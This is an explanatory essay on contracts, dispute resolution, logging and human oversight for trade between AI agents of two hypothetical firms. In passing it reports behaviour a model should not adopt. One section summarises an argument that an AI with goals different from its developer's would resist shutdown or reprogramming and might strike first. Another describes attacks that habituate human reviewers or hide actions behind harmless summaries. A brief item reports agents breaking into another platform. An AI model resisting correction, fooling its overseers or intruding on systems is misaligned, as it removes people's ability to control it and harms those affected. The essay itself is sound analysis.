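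The 5,000 disputes might divide like this:

| Disputes | Number | Total value | How to decide them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, $800 each | 5 | $4,000 | A person reviews each one | $125 |
| Small, with a shared cause | 3,000 | $3,600 | A person decides once for the batch | $100 |
| Small and unrelated | 1,995 | $2,400 | A rule | Almost nothing |

The cost falls from $125,000 to about $225. Software therefore has to group disputes by cause, for example by looking for many complaints about the same server in the same hour.

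The best evidence that software can settle most small disputes comes from eBay. Colin Rule, who ran its online dispute system, has said that it handled more than 60 million disputes a year and settled about 90% without an employee. If Northway and Calder had a person review the remaining 10% of their 5,000 disputes, the 500 reviews would cost $12,500, which is more than all 5,000 disputes are worth. Their agreement therefore needs a rule that ends a small dispute even when the software can't tell who is right.

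If disputes were settled by splitting the sum, Northway could dispute every $1.90 order and get 95 cents back. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed protocol for disputes between AI agents, limits each company's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. With that limit, Northway could dispute 2,500 of its 500,000 monthly orders and dishonestly gain at most $2,375 a month, or 0.25% of what it spends. Calder could accept that loss, but if Northway reached the limit every month, a person at Calder should ask why.

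### Five steps

A dispute clause can start with the cheapest method and move to a slower one only if the dispute is still open and large enough.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Time | How the result takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing records | Code that both companies run | Signed orders, delivery receipts, meter readings | Seconds | A correction in the next net payment |
| Negotiation | The two AI agents, within set limits | The same records | One day | A signed settlement, then the next net payment |
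| Decision by software | A neutral service that both companies have named | The records and a short statement from each side | Hours | As a contract debt, in the next net payment |
| Arbitration | A human arbitrator, perhaps with a draft written by AI | Full written submissions | Two months or more | An award that courts can enforce, often abroad as well |
| Court | A judge | Whatever the rules of evidence allow | Often more than a year | A judgment, which can be harder to enforce abroad |

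Companies that trade regularly enforce most decisions through their next net payment. If software decides that Calder owes Northway a $1.90 refund, the two servers subtract $1.90 from what Northway pays that day. Strangers who trade once have no running account, so they depend on checks before payment or on money in escrow. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* describes deciding disputes after a failure as uneconomic for large numbers of small payments. It similarly suggests checking delivery around the time of payment, or reconciling accounts in batches where the companies have a lasting relationship.

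Comparing records works only if the order states what counts as performance. Under Stone's draft, each order includes its own tests, such as a required file format or a small program that checks the result. Northway could ask for forty route files, each ending at the right depot, within twelve minutes. Code can check all of that, but not whether a route sends a lorry down a lane too narrow for it.

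Stone also sorts disputes by whether code can decide them. Code can decide whether a signature is valid, whether someone had revoked an agent's authority, and whether an order exceeded its limits. It can also decide whether work was late if the order states a deadline. Disputes over poor quality, an unclear specification, or a result that passes every test but is useless to the buyer need judgment. According to Stone, about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online jury service, are about unclear specifications rather than whether the work was done. Stone gives no source for the figure, but it is a good reason to put effort into the tests.

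If the records don't settle the matter, the agents can negotiate, but the stronger model would probably get more than its share. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tested price bargaining. Sealed offers reduce that advantage. Suppose Northway and Calder disagree about a $200 job. Northway's agent secretly enters the smallest refund it would accept, $90, and Calder's agent secretly enters the largest it would pay, $130. Because Calder's figure is higher than Northway's, a program sets the refund at the midpoint, $110. If Calder's figure were lower, neither side would learn the other's figure, and the dispute would go to the next step after a day. The annex of keys should state how much each agent may settle for.

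### Software and paid juries as judges

Two proposals for the third step are internet drafts, documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and publication does not mean that the IETF endorses it.

The earlier draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), expired on 17 April 2026. It defines the messages that pass between two agents and a dispute service: the claim, notice to the other side, the response, evidence from each side, the decision, and notice of the decision. In its example, one company claims $5,000 from another because responses took longer than 200 milliseconds, and a panel of two AI judges and one human decides the case. The service issues the decision as a data file, which a smart contract can carry out, and as a PDF for people.

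Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the first service built on the protocol. The draft lets the parties choose the legal method, and its section on binding decisions relies on a "Federal Dispute Act", which doesn't exist. Kotecha presumably meant the Federal Arbitration Act. A company shouldn't rely on the draft's legal content, but the message formats would be useful to anyone building such a service.

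Stone's draft, which runs until 8 March 2027, is more careful about law and covers only deals between American businesses. The smallest deals have no dispute process. For larger deals, a panel of AI arbitrators decides claims of up to $1,000 within four hours, and human arbitrators decide larger claims within a day. The claimant pays 10% of the deal's value, with a minimum of $1, and gets the fee back if it wins. On a $1.90 order, a claimant that would lose the whole fee can expect to gain from filing only if its chance of winning is above about 34%, the point at which the expected gain ($1.90 × 0.34) roughly equals the expected loss ($1 × 0.66).

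Under Stone's rules, an AI agent may only flag a problem, and the company or a delegate, such as its compliance team, has to file the claim. If that means a person must act, filing costs more than the $1.90 order is worth. The draft is also inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. In one table, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel. Stone credits much of the design to a session among nine AI agents and recommends a 90-day trial before anyone relies on the draft.

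Kleros has more of a track record. It has decided more than a thousand disputes since 2018, many of them about whether an entry belonged on an online list. Would-be jurors deposit the service's tokens, and a program draws jurors at random, favouring those who deposited more. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and the others lose part of their deposit. This pays jurors to predict how the others will vote, which usually, but not always, means finding the right answer. An appeal goes to a jury about twice as large.

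A similar system run by the UMA project shows the danger. In March 2025 its token holders had to decide a bet of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. One holder cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts, and the bet paid out as if there had been an agreement, although the countries had not signed one. Polymarket, which hosted the bet, accepted that users had expected the opposite result but gave no refunds. Northway would be unwise to let token holders decide a $20,000 claim if Calder could buy the tokens.

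The UK's Digital Dispute Resolution Rules (2021) provide a legal basis for decisions like these. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers and judges, wrote them for disputes about digital assets and smart contracts. Parties can adopt the rules with one sentence, which may be in code. If their system already settles disputes automatically, for example by carrying out the decision of a jury or an AI program, the outcome binds them. Other disputes go to an expert or an arbitrator, who aims to decide within 30 days and can move or cancel the digital assets directly. Parties may stay anonymous to each other, but not to the tribunal. Arbitration is private, so it is not publicly known how often people have used the rules.

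### The AI Arbitrator

A human arbitrator decides the cases handled by the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), each side submits documents and corrects the software's summary of its case. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The parties do not see the draft.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. It first took claims of up to $25,000, according to the National Law Review. It had not issued an award by March 2026, as Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) noted. The association has since extended it to other commercial cases and advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time (*AI Arbitrator*). Those figures can rest on only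 a few months of completed cases. As of July 2026, the service accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California, according to the association's *Release Notes*.

A claimant pays $2,500, however many claims it brings in one case. That is too much for a dispute over one $1.90 order, but if Northway filed all 5,000 of a month's disputes together, the fee would come to 50 cents each. If each side used its full time, the case would take at least nine weeks. Both sides have to agree to this procedure, and a case goes to ordinary arbitration if the respondent refuses. The master agreement should therefore specify in advance the rules and which disputes qualify. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* expects such clauses, limited, for example, to two-party disputes up to a maximum sum.

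Applying the $310 test to a $2,500 fee would reserve arbitration for claims above about $31,000. But arbitration is worth paying for even when the outcome is obvious, because it also binds a company that refuses to accept any cheaper decision. Northway and Calder might set the minimum at $5,000 and let either company combine smaller claims to reach it.

### Would a foreign court enforce the award?

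If Calder refuses to pay and its assets are in another country, Northway needs a court there to enforce the award. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. The three relevant here allow a court to refuse if the losing party did not get proper notice or could not present its case, if the tribunal or procedure was not what the parties had agreed, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

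The Convention does not say that an arbitrator must be human, but its drafters had no reason to address the question. Some national laws do require a natural person, including Dutch law and, for domestic cases, French law. England's Arbitration Act provides that an arbitrator's authority "is personal and ceases on his death", which is hard to apply to a program.

The closest ruling is *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, in which the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitral award in April 2026. A care home operator and its association had claimed about C$1,225,000, and the arbitrator rejected the claim as too late. An AI tool had invented all the legal authorities cited in the award. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the judge held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to the arbitrator's own reasoned decision, and that this arbitrator had in effect delegated it.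 The judge did not ban the use of AI, and said that an award with a few wrong citations could stand. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind.

If the companies had expressly chosen software, though, it would be the tribunal they had agreed on. The losing side could still argue that public policy requires a human judge, and the Québec court's concern for public confidence in justice would support that argument. No court has settled the point. It is safer to treat the software's decision as a term of the contract, like an expert's valuation. English courts uphold an expert's decision unless there was fraud or the expert answered the wrong question. Northway could then sue for the money as a debt, and if it needed an award to use abroad, a human arbitrator could review the case and sign one. This has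 worked once with a paid jury instead of software, when a Mexican court in 2021 enforced an award over a lease that required the arbitrator to adopt the verdict of Kleros jurors.

Notice is the easier problem to fix. Suppose Calder files a $40,000 claim at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the dispute service notifies Northway's AI agent, and the agent ignores the message because it does not recognise it. Under Kotecha's protocol, the service may decide against a party that misses the deadline. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, a case also proceeds without a response, but the respondent has ten business days to respond and is notified by email or through the platform. Under the British rules, a first response is due within three days.

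Courts generally accept notice that reached an address the parties agreed on, even if nobody read it. But Northway would have a much better defence if the only notice went to software and the deadline passed over a weekend. In 2018, China's Supreme People's Court told judges not to enforce arbitration awards that online lenders had obtained against borrowers before any dispute arose. It also treated an award as defective if the borrower had no chance to offer evidence or a defence. The master agreement should require notice of any claim that could lead to an award to go to a named address that people monitor, and allow at least ten business days to answer. Notices between servers are enough for disputes under $310, because nobody will try to enforce those awards abroad.

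### Logs

Nobody at either company saw the $1.90 purchase, so an arbitrator has only the records to go on. If each company keeps its own, and Calder's show delivery at 2:04 while Northway's show 2:15, the arbitrator has no reason to prefer either. Each server should therefore sign what it sends and keep what it receives. Northway then holds Calder's signed receipt, and Calder can't later claim to have sent something different.

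In Kotecha's protocol, each entry in a dispute file also contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks every later link. The companies could do the same with all their deals by exchanging and signing one fingerprint of the log every hour. A million two-kilobyte records a month take up about two gigabytes, so both companies can keep everything for six years, the usual time limit for contract claims in England and New York.

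A linked log proves that nobody changed an entry later, but the entry may have been wrong when the server wrote it. If one company's clock was eleven minutes slow, the log will preserve the wrong time. The agreement should name an outside time source and let either company show that a sensor or clock was faulty.

The agreement should also settle what happens when a log is missing. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them, so a company that lost its logs through carelessness could suffer little. Card payments have a stricter rule. When a cardholder disputes a charge as unauthorised, the merchant generally bears the loss unless it can prove authorisation, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains. Northway and Calder can copy this rule by making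 the seller prove delivery and the buyer prove that it sent any complaint. A company that cannot produce a record the agreement required it to keep loses on that point. If both logs are gone, the last net statement that neither company challenged within 30 days should stand.

Most disputes will be decided using the messages between the servers. Each company also holds private records of what its own agent read and the reasons it generated. Northway would not want Calder to see its budget or its other suppliers' prices, so the agreement could allow only a human arbitrator to see these records, and only in cases above $5,000. A language model's written reasons may differ from what actually produced its output, so an arbitrator should give more weight to what the agent received and did.

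### Why courts will decide the first cases

Few companies have a clause like this, and judges will decide the other companies' disputes. Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman argue in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026) that courts and regulators will apply doctrines designed for people, with results that AAA-ICDR summarises as "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable". They note that the legal structure of ordinary online shopping developed gradually, with a person there to consent at each stage.

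Consumer Finance Monitor lists several kinds of expected dispute. Companies may find that they have ratified deals their agents negotiated. Parties will fight over what an agent actually agreed to. One error, repeated across thousands or millions of transactions, may produce a class action, in which many claimants sue together. Stablecoin payments may be irreversible, in which case a party that loses money will have to seek it from the other side instead of its own bank. Class actions also address the cost of suing over small amounts, since a lawyer who would never take one $2 claim may take a million of them.

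An arbitration clause would not keep all of these cases out of court. In the United States a judge normally decides whether the parties made an arbitration agreement, and a company will deny making one if its agent accepted the clause without authority. In *Coinbase v Suski* (2024), customers had accepted two contracts, one sending disputes to arbitration and the other to California's courts. The Supreme Court held that a court must decide which contract governs. The same question will arise when two AI agents exchange conflicting terms. Northway and Calder avoid most of these problems because people sign their master agreement, including its arbitration clause.

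McCormack ran the American Arbitration Association when the paper appeared. The legal software company Clio has since chosen McCormack as its general manager of judiciary (Law360, *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*). The association sells dispute resolution and has partnered commercially with Integra Ledger to authenticate documents. In July 2026 it announced a panel for disputes about smart contracts and digital assets (American Arbitration Association, *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). These interests don't make the warning wrong, since courts do decide new questions case by case, but companies should compare other providers before adopting the remedy.

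The Legal Context Protocol has optional dispute fields that any provider can fill in. They give the method, the jurisdiction, a contact, the clause's fingerprint, the address of its text, and a catalogue of the provider's services from which an agent can build a clause. Integra's own version, described in the protocol's *Reference Implementation*, connects to the American Arbitration Association and promotes the association's awards as enforceable in more than 170 countries, without mentioning the New York Convention's exceptions to enforcement.

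The fields also have no entry for a minimum claim, for combining small claims, or for the time allowed to respond. The single entry for jurisdiction, such as "New York, USA", could mean the law that governs the contract, the legal home of the arbitration, or the courts that hear everything else. An agent that builds its own clause from a provider's catalogue could agree to a $2,500 procedure for a $2 dispute. Northway and Calder should put one clause in the signed agreement, point the dispute fields to it, and bar their agents from choosing another.

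## Where an accountable person must remain

Northway and Calder need people for some steps even if software decides nearly all their disputes. Policies on AI often use one phrase, "human in the loop", for all such steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that this person might set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor a stream of actions or investigate an incident afterwards. These are different safeguards, and a contract has to keep at least three roles separate.

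### Party, decision-maker and reviewer

The party is the company that owes the money and can be sued by the other side. Every order needs one, including the $1.90 purchase, but a company can become the party to all its orders by signing the master agreement once. An AI agent can't be the party. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, so trusting one for its good record is not the same as trusting an employee.

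The decision-maker is a named person who has the power to commit the company, such as Northway's finance director, and who has a deputy for nights and holidays. The reviewer checks a single transaction before it goes ahead, and might be a planner with no power to change the contract.

Filling one of these roles does not fill the others. A planner could approve every order even if the company that owed the money could not pay. Northway could be fully liable for a million deals that nobody had reviewed. A clause that required only "human oversight" would leave it unclear which role the companies had promised to fill.

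| Step | Who has to act, besides the party itself | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the master agreement | An officer with authority to sign | Every later deal rests on this consent |
| Raising an agent's limits | Decision-maker | The limit determines how much the company can lose |
| Ordinary orders | Nobody | Checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents |
| Large or irreversible orders | Reviewer | One mistake can cost more than a month of reviews |
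| Receiving formal notices | Decision-maker or deputy | Deadlines run even if only software has read the notice |
| Ending all transactions | Decision-maker | Waiting may be the better choice |
| Valuing ended transactions | Software collects quotes, and the decision-maker signs the result | The company doing the sum gains from a high figure |
| Answering a claim | Decision-maker, if the claim could lead to an award | A missed answer can lose the case |
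| Paying | Nobody for routine sums, a reviewer for unusual ones | The company may not be able to reverse a payment |

UETA might let two AI agents form the master agreement, but it treats the intention behind an automated deal as coming from a company's decision to use the software. That reasoning is weakest for a master agreement that fixes liability and gives up the right to go to court. An officer can remove the doubt in a few minutes by signing the agreement.

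Setting a $5,000 limit is the most efficient use of a person's time in the agreement, because one decision governs hundreds of thousands of orders. Blycha and colleagues call this kind of rule "judgment written in advance". Software can safely lower a limit by itself, for example when an agent behaves oddly, but a person must approve any increase, because a limit does not constrain an agent that can raise it.

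A person must decide whether to terminate a contract after a default, because the party entitled to terminate may do better by waiting. Suppose Northway is $31,000 behind with its bills, and ending its bookings at today's prices would save Calder $50,000. The close-out formula gives −$50,000 + $31,000, so Calder would have to pay $19,000 to the company that had defaulted. If Northway is only short of cash for a week, Calder would do better to wait. If Northway is about to fail, Calder could lose its right to terminate by waiting, because of the UK's Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020. A program set to terminate as soon as a debt passed $30,000 would do so in both cases.

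Valuation also calls for judgment. ISDA's 2002 Master Agreement requires the company doing the calculation to act in good faith and use commercially reasonable procedures. Software can collect three quotes for a van, but a person has to decide whether a refrigerated van is a fair comparison and explain that decision to an arbitrator.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter about payments than the table. It recommends that low-risk reading of data go ahead with logging, but that payments, deletions and changes to permissions need fresh approval from the agent's owner. Northway could not approve 500,000 payments a month, but it could approve the thirty it would make if it netted its debts daily. With hourly settlement it would make about 730, so a person should see only the exceptions, such as a new payee or a sum 50% above the usual one.

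### How large an order needs approval

As with disputes, a person's time has to prevent more loss than it costs. The lowest order value that justifies an approval is:

Threshold = cost of a review ÷ (chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × share of the price lost)

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and costs $10, one large order in 200 is a mistake, and the reviewer catches four out of five mistakes. If Northway cannot cancel a mistaken order and has no use for what it bought, it loses the whole price, so review is worth its cost above a threshold of $10 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8 × 1), or $2,500. If it can cancel within ten minutes for 15% of the price, the threshold rises to about $16,700. A reviewer would check the mistaken $20,000 order for computing hours in either case, but a $4,000 order only if Northway could not cancel it. The higher threshold applies only if software spots the mistake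 within the ten-minute cancellation window.

A right to cancel replaces many approvals. The threshold should also apply to each key's daily total, because an agent could otherwise split one $20,000 order into five smaller ones to stay under it.

A sum of money is a better test than the word "risky" for deciding which orders need a person's approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents, and their agreement on which were risky scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the master agreement required approval of "risky" orders, the companies would disagree about which orders had needed it. Both companies can check an order's price and whether it is on a list of purchases that nobody can cancel.

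AI companies have reached a similar position with their own products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks its user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that software should send reviewers only uncertain or high-impact actions.

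### When an approver protects nobody

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human review works only if the reviewer has enough information to judge an action, enough time, the power to intervene, and some way to change the outcome. Suppose Northway's night planner sees an approval prompt that reads "Approve computing order, $20,000?" with no sign of the original request. The planner has forty other prompts to clear, doesn't know whether rejecting one will stop a lorry, and can't reach Calder. This review meets none of the four conditions, but Northway's records would show that a person approved the order.

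The timing of the person's review also matters. If the agent has already sent the order and Calder has reserved the capacity, pressing "reject" can at most start a cancellation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a question asked after an irreversible act as notification rather than control.

Even a good reviewer can't keep up with ordinary orders, because Northway's agent places 700 an hour, or about one every five seconds. At thirty seconds per order, reviewing them all would take about six people working at once, or about twenty on eight-hour shifts to cover the month. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how much an approver has to keep in mind, including the agent's plan, its earlier actions, its sources and the possible side effects of the next step. Current screens do little to help approvers keep track of this.

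Reviewers also check each request less carefully as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is in the habit of clicking "approve". Reid and colleagues add that people tend to trust automated output too much and gradually lose the skills they need to find mistakes. Oversight can weaken this way long before anything visibly goes wrong. A fraudster can exploit the habit of approving by triggering 200 harmless requests before sending a harmful one. The Singapore Consensus notes that Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks, as well as harmless-looking summaries that hide what a reviewer is approving.

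More approvers do not necessarily help. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken $900 million payment to Revlon's lenders.

An approver in name only can leave Northway worse off than having no approver. Under the agreement, an order above the limit is not binding until a person at Northway confirms it. If the planner confirms it without reading it, the order becomes binding, and Calder has good evidence that Northway meant it. The planner may also be blamed for a system that nobody could have supervised. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

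Northway can test its reviewers by inserting known errors among the requests and counting how many they catch, as Reid and colleagues recommend. If they catch a quarter instead of four-fifths, the threshold for a cancellable order rises from $16,700 to about $53,000, and reviewing a $20,000 order costs more than it saves. Northway could then send reviewers fewer requests with better evidence, or stop requiring approval and rely on limits in code. Reid and colleagues also suggest a maximum workload for each reviewer, beyond which the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or find more reviewers.

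For ordinary orders, people can watch totals instead. If someone notices an odd pattern and stops the agent after five minutes, Northway will have placed about 58 more orders, worth $110. That person needs the power to stop the agent mid-task. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a consent screen at the start does not provide that power.

### What the law already requires

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The legislature passed the section in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). Unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet opposed it (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316*).

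If Northway's agent sends so many requests that Calder's server crashes, Northway can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that something else caused the crash, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that Calder was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that the statute does not create strict liability, under which Northway would be liable however careful it had been. Calder hardly needs the statute to collect on unpaid orders, because UETA already attributes those orders to Northway.

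Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 also enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any governmental entity from granting or recognising personhood in AI, as well as in land, plants and the weather. Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI, software and machines from the meaning of "person" throughout its code, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would also declare AI systems non-sentient.

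In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost explains that many legislators want to prevent companies from shifting liability to their software. He criticises the laws for settling the question of AI consciousness permanently, with no expiry date or scientific review. The laws change little for Northway and Calder, whose agents were never parties to the agreement. They also do not identify which company is responsible for an agent, so the annex of keys still has to do that.

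Company law gives Northway's directors a reason to supervise its agents. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and Australian law has a similar rule. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court held directors responsible for approving accounts that misclassified large short-term debts, although managers and auditors had checked them. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

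Blycha and colleagues argue that, under these duties, directors ought to know about AI agents that staff use without approval, and that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. On that view, Northway's board would be responsible for the forgotten trial agent. The cases they rely on concern matters such as accounts, cyber security and food, so a court would have to extend them to AI agents. Directors owe these duties to their own company, so Calder usually can't sue Northway's directors for breaching them. But if Northway becomes insolvent, a liquidator can sue them and share any money recovered among its creditors.

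Few laws require a person to make a particular decision, and those that do mostly protect individuals. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists bills signed on 30 September that prohibit employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and lawyers from fully handing over core legal work to AI. The rule for lawyers would affect a Californian lawyer defending Northway against a claim. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, but the Act does not list buying freight or computing as a high-risk use. Northway and Calder therefore have to write the requirement themselves for nearly every step in the table.

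### Whether an AI system should hold contract rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that future AI systems should be able to become parties to contracts, own property and sue for injuries. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work and pursue long-term plans of their own. Its aim is to prevent a violent conflict between such systems and people.

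Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system has reason to resist because either would stop it achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 points to each side, a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5 instead of 3, and attacking a hostile one yields 1 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 point each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

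Threatening to punish an AI system does little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off isn't credible while its capabilities keep growing. Contracts work better in Salib and Goldstein's model because both sides gain from each trade, and trade ends if one side defeats the other. If future trade is worth another 10 points to each side, peace with a peaceful opponent yields 13 points and a surprise attack still yields 5. A side that expects an attack would still strike first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Salib and Goldstein agree that contract rights are not a complete solution.

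The main objection to making an AI agent a party to the contract is that the people behind it could escape responsibility. If Northway's agent were the buyer and owned $300, Calder could recover only $300 of a $20,000 claim and couldn't seize Northway's lorries for the rest. DeMott's analysis supports this objection, since an AI agent has neither legal capacity nor assets. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that an agent has no reputation or freedom to lose, so liability can't deter it.

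In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, including the Roman *universitas*, the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river, all act through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Personhood alone would let someone name an AI agent in a lawsuit, but it would not give the agent a representative or money, or give anyone a way to stop it.

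Salib and Goldstein can reply that their proposal includes property rights, and a system that owned something could lose it. They regard these rights as necessary before the law can impose duties on AI systems, and point out that corporations already have the same rights. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors disagree that rights must come first. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them persons.

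*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes keeping AI systems tied to people through the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and people own. AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, so it may be impossible to tell which one caused a harm. Courts would instead deal with the company and would not need to count the systems inside it. The A-corp would need new legislation in many places, since Delaware, the UK and Australia all require a company to have at least one human director. In 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed companies that AI agents would both own and manage.

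With an A-corp, Calder would know whom to sue, but not whether that company could pay. Shareholders normally risk only what they have invested, so a person could own an A-corp with only $300 in it. The proposals also address a problem that Northway and Calder don't have. Their agents trade for companies that already own lorries and data centres, so even a reader persuaded by Salib and Goldstein has no reason to replace those companies as parties.

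### A company with no money behind it

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was an obvious defendant, and California sued it in November. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* considers cases where no useful defendant exists, such as an agent run through a shell company that has a registered owner but no assets to pay claims.

Northway could easily form a subsidiary with $3,000 in the bank and register its agent's key in that company's name. The buyer would then be a legal person, even though the agent is not. Statutes that bar the "autonomous AI" defence or AI personhood would not help Calder, because the subsidiary would not dispute its liability but would be unable to pay.

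The shell would also be less careful. Suppose a $500 review would prevent a 10% chance of a mistake that costs Calder $20,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so a company that had to pay in full would buy the review. The shell can lose at most $3,000, which makes its expected loss $300, so it would skip the review. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. American courts sometimes make a parent company pay the debts of a subsidiary it has abused, and English courts almost never do, so Calder needs protection beforehand.

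| Protection | What it gives Calder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from the parent company | A claim against the company that owns the lorries | Worth little if the whole group fails |
| Bond from a bank or surety | Payment up to a fixed sum, which the issuer then recovers from Northway | Costs a yearly fee and covers only that sum |
| Liability insurance | Payment for accidental damage | Normally excludes unpaid bills, and may exclude AI |
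| Minimum capital | A buyer with something to lose | Debts can grow between checks |
| Registration | The name of a responsible company, and a way to suspend its agents | Gives a name but no money |

Northway's industry combines several of these. Most American hauliers that carry goods for hire between states need at least $750,000 of liability insurance to operate, and freight brokers need a $75,000 bond or trust fund to cover carriers and shippers they fail to pay. A 2026 Tennessee law likewise bars clerks from registering a vehicle for the first time without proof of insurance, according to CTAS, a service that advises the state's counties.

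Rajagopalan would model rules for AI agents on those for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and hauliers. The rules would require registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, records of an agent's whole life and a power to suspend it. According to Pearson, Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, which any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve. Blycha and colleagues also want a registry. They warn that strict liability could put companies off using agents at all unless there is infrastructure such as a registry and a way to insure the risk.

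Registration has limits. Pearson points out that an agent could use stolen credentials, private hardware or a provider that ignores the rules, or could pay a person to open an account. A business that regulators shut down may also register again under a new name, as some American haulage carriers do. Capital requirements that are too high could push trade towards countries with lower ones.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI to general liability policies. If Northway showed Calder a certificate for $1 million of cover, the policy might still pay nothing for a mistake by Northway's agent. Calder should ask for the exclusions as well as the amount of cover.

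For routine orders, hourly settlement is cheaper than any of these protections. It leaves Calder with an expected loss of about $23 a year, while a $60,000 bond at 2% would cost Northway $1,200. For large bookings and damage claims, the company that owns the lorries should give a guarantee, which costs almost nothing as long as the group is financially sound. An officer of that company should sign the guarantee, and it should cover every key in the annex, including any that Northway adds later.

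Calder can't expect a guarantee from a stranger whose agent is buying eight cents' worth of data. It can avoid unpaid bills by demanding payment in advance. But if a shell company's agent damages Calder's servers, only a bond or insurance that the law or a platform had already required would pay for the repairs.
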